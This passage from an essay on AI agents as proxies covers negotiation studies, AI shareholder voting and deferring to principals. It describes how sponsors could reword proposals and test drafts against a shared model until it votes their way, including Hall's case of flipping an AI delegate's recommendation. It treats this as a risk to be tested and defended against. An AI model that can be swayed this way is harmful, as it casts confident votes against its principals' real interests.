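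An agent can also bargain badly when it knows exactly what its principal wants. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations using nine language models. In each, one agent acted for a buyer and the other for a supplier. Their instructions included the formulas for each side's profit, so the agents did not have to guess what either side wanted. The weakest group of models still accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest.

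A simple check of the profits would catch those contracts, but not an agent that settles for a poor share of the gains. When OpenAI's models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer got 40% of the gains on average. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the buyer got 70%. A company's choice of model could therefore cost it a good deal of money even if none of its contracts looked wrong.

Each side's patience, as stated in the instructions, had the largest influence on who gained. Liang and Xu point out that this stated patience need not match the principal's real patience, and that choosing it well raises the principal's payoff. A buyer may do better with an agent that misstates her patience than with one that represents her accurately. A defender of matching could say that she would have bluffed too, but then the agent has to predict her tactics as well as her preferences.

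Earlier work also found large differences between agents. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), users with less capable agents lost money to those with stronger ones. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people wrote instructions for agents that competed against each other. Warmth contributed to success, and dominance helped agents claim more of the value in the deals they made. In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference after Anthropic controlled for those sellers' higher asking prices. Some people are better than others at getting an agent to pursue their aims, a skill that *Agentic Interactions* calls "machine fluency". Two principals with the same preferences could therefore get quite different results from the same model.

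### When others can predict the proxy

The more predictable a proxy's choices are, the easier it is for others to plan around them. Suppose a bill's sponsors would go as far as a 55% cut in emissions to win the climate legislator's vote. If they learn that her proxy accepts anything above 40%, they will offer 41%. She might have got more herself, because they couldn't have been sure where she would stop. Her past votes don't show how she responds to people who know her limit, since nobody knew it when she cast them.

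Sponsors can also change a proposal's text to sway the agent. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall describes giving his agent a politically charged shareholder proposal. The agent recommended the vote he would have cast, for reasons he recognised as his own. He then changed the text without changing what the proposal asked the company to do, and the agent recommended the opposite vote. The system he had built to imitate ISS was harder to sway, but he reversed its recommendation on one controversial proposal too.

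These systems could score well on past proposals and still have this weakness, because the people who wrote those proposals were trying to persuade human readers. A sponsor who has access to the same model in advance can test different drafts on it. Suppose an AI wrongly supports a certain kind of proposal 5% of the time, depending on the wording. If the sponsor tests 20 drafts and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one wins the AI's support is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Drafts of the same proposal are similar, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

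Clever wording sways people too, and campaigns have long tested their slogans. But thousands of investors reading a proposal will judge it differently, while their AIs may all run on the same few models. Hall imagines a future in which three systems control 80% of proxy votes, so anyone who wants to win needs to study only those three. If a wording misleads one of them, the errors it makes for all its users push the vote in the same direction.

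### Deferring to the principal

Someone who trusts accurate predictors can accept all of this and limit the proxy to routine choices, where its vote doesn't affect what comes next, there is nothing to trade, and a mistake does little harm. Most of a small shareholder's ballots are like that. But she would give up whatever a good trader might have won for her. Somebody also still has to decide which votes are routine, and a proposal that looks like last year's may differ in one clause that she cares about.

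The proxy could also consult her in uncertain cases. Hall suggests warning users when a small change in wording reverses an AI's recommendation. A proxy could apply the same test by rephrasing each proposal several ways and consulting her if its votes differ. Hall also advises treating an AI as one adviser among many instead of letting it decide alone.

Besides checking for low confidence, a proxy needs some way to detect when a case is unlike those it learned from, because its prediction can be wrong even when its confidence is high. The proxy that wrongly classified the climate legislator as a moderate did so with near certainty.

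The investor can test whether her AI refers the right votes to her by voting on all of them in advance, without knowing which ones it would refer. Suppose the AI would get 10 of 100 votes wrong, and it refers 20 of the 100 to her. If it picks the 20 at random, they will include two of the ten mistakes on average. That leaves 8 mistakes in the 80 votes it casts itself, the same 10% error rate as before. If the 20 include eight of the ten, it makes 2 mistakes in 80, or 2.5%. If she voted only on the questions it referred, nobody would find the mistakes in the votes it was confident enough to cast itself.

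The AI should also have to beat a simple rule. If 15 of the 100 proposals concerned her own industry and all ten mistakes were among them, always asking her about proposals in that industry would catch every mistake with five fewer questions. The test should also give more weight to the mistakes that matter more to her.

A sample of ordinary ballots would still be too easy a test. The test would also have to include bills stronger than any in the record, last-chance votes, offers to trade, and situations created by the proxy's own earlier choices. It would need proposals reworded by people who know when the proxy asks for help and are trying to make it confidently wrong.

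The principal's role needs testing as well, because people don't always improve a decision when it comes back to them. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips. The researchers set the chips' value to each player. In one game, players could get advice from an AI adviser before making an offer. In another, an AI coach could comment on offers they had drafted, and in the third, they could let an AI delegate act for them. More people preferred the adviser (44%) than the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains. With the adviser and the coach, players often changed or ignored good proposals.

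In that game, the assigned values determined what each player wanted, so a player who overruled the AI was usually giving up money. When a proxy has to guess what its principal wants, an override may be the only way to prevent a mistake. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the AI acts by default but shows how confident it is and gives the person a window of time to veto each decision. Their experiment included neither feature. A trial would have to use real principals with other things to do, because a veto window doesn't protect people who don't open the message, and few users of Habermolt ever revised their agents' opinions.

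Rare mistakes would take many votes to find. A proxy that errs on 1% of the votes it casts itself has about a 5% chance of casting 299 without a mistake, so an investor would have to check roughly 300 votes, and find no mistakes, to be reasonably confident that its error rate is below 1%. Few investors would fill in that many ballots to check an AI meant to save them that work. A fund could pool results from many investors who each answered a few dozen questions. This would show how well deference works on average, but the average could conceal a small group of investors whose AIs are confidently wrong about them, much as the overall accuracy of spatial models concealed their error about the Squad.
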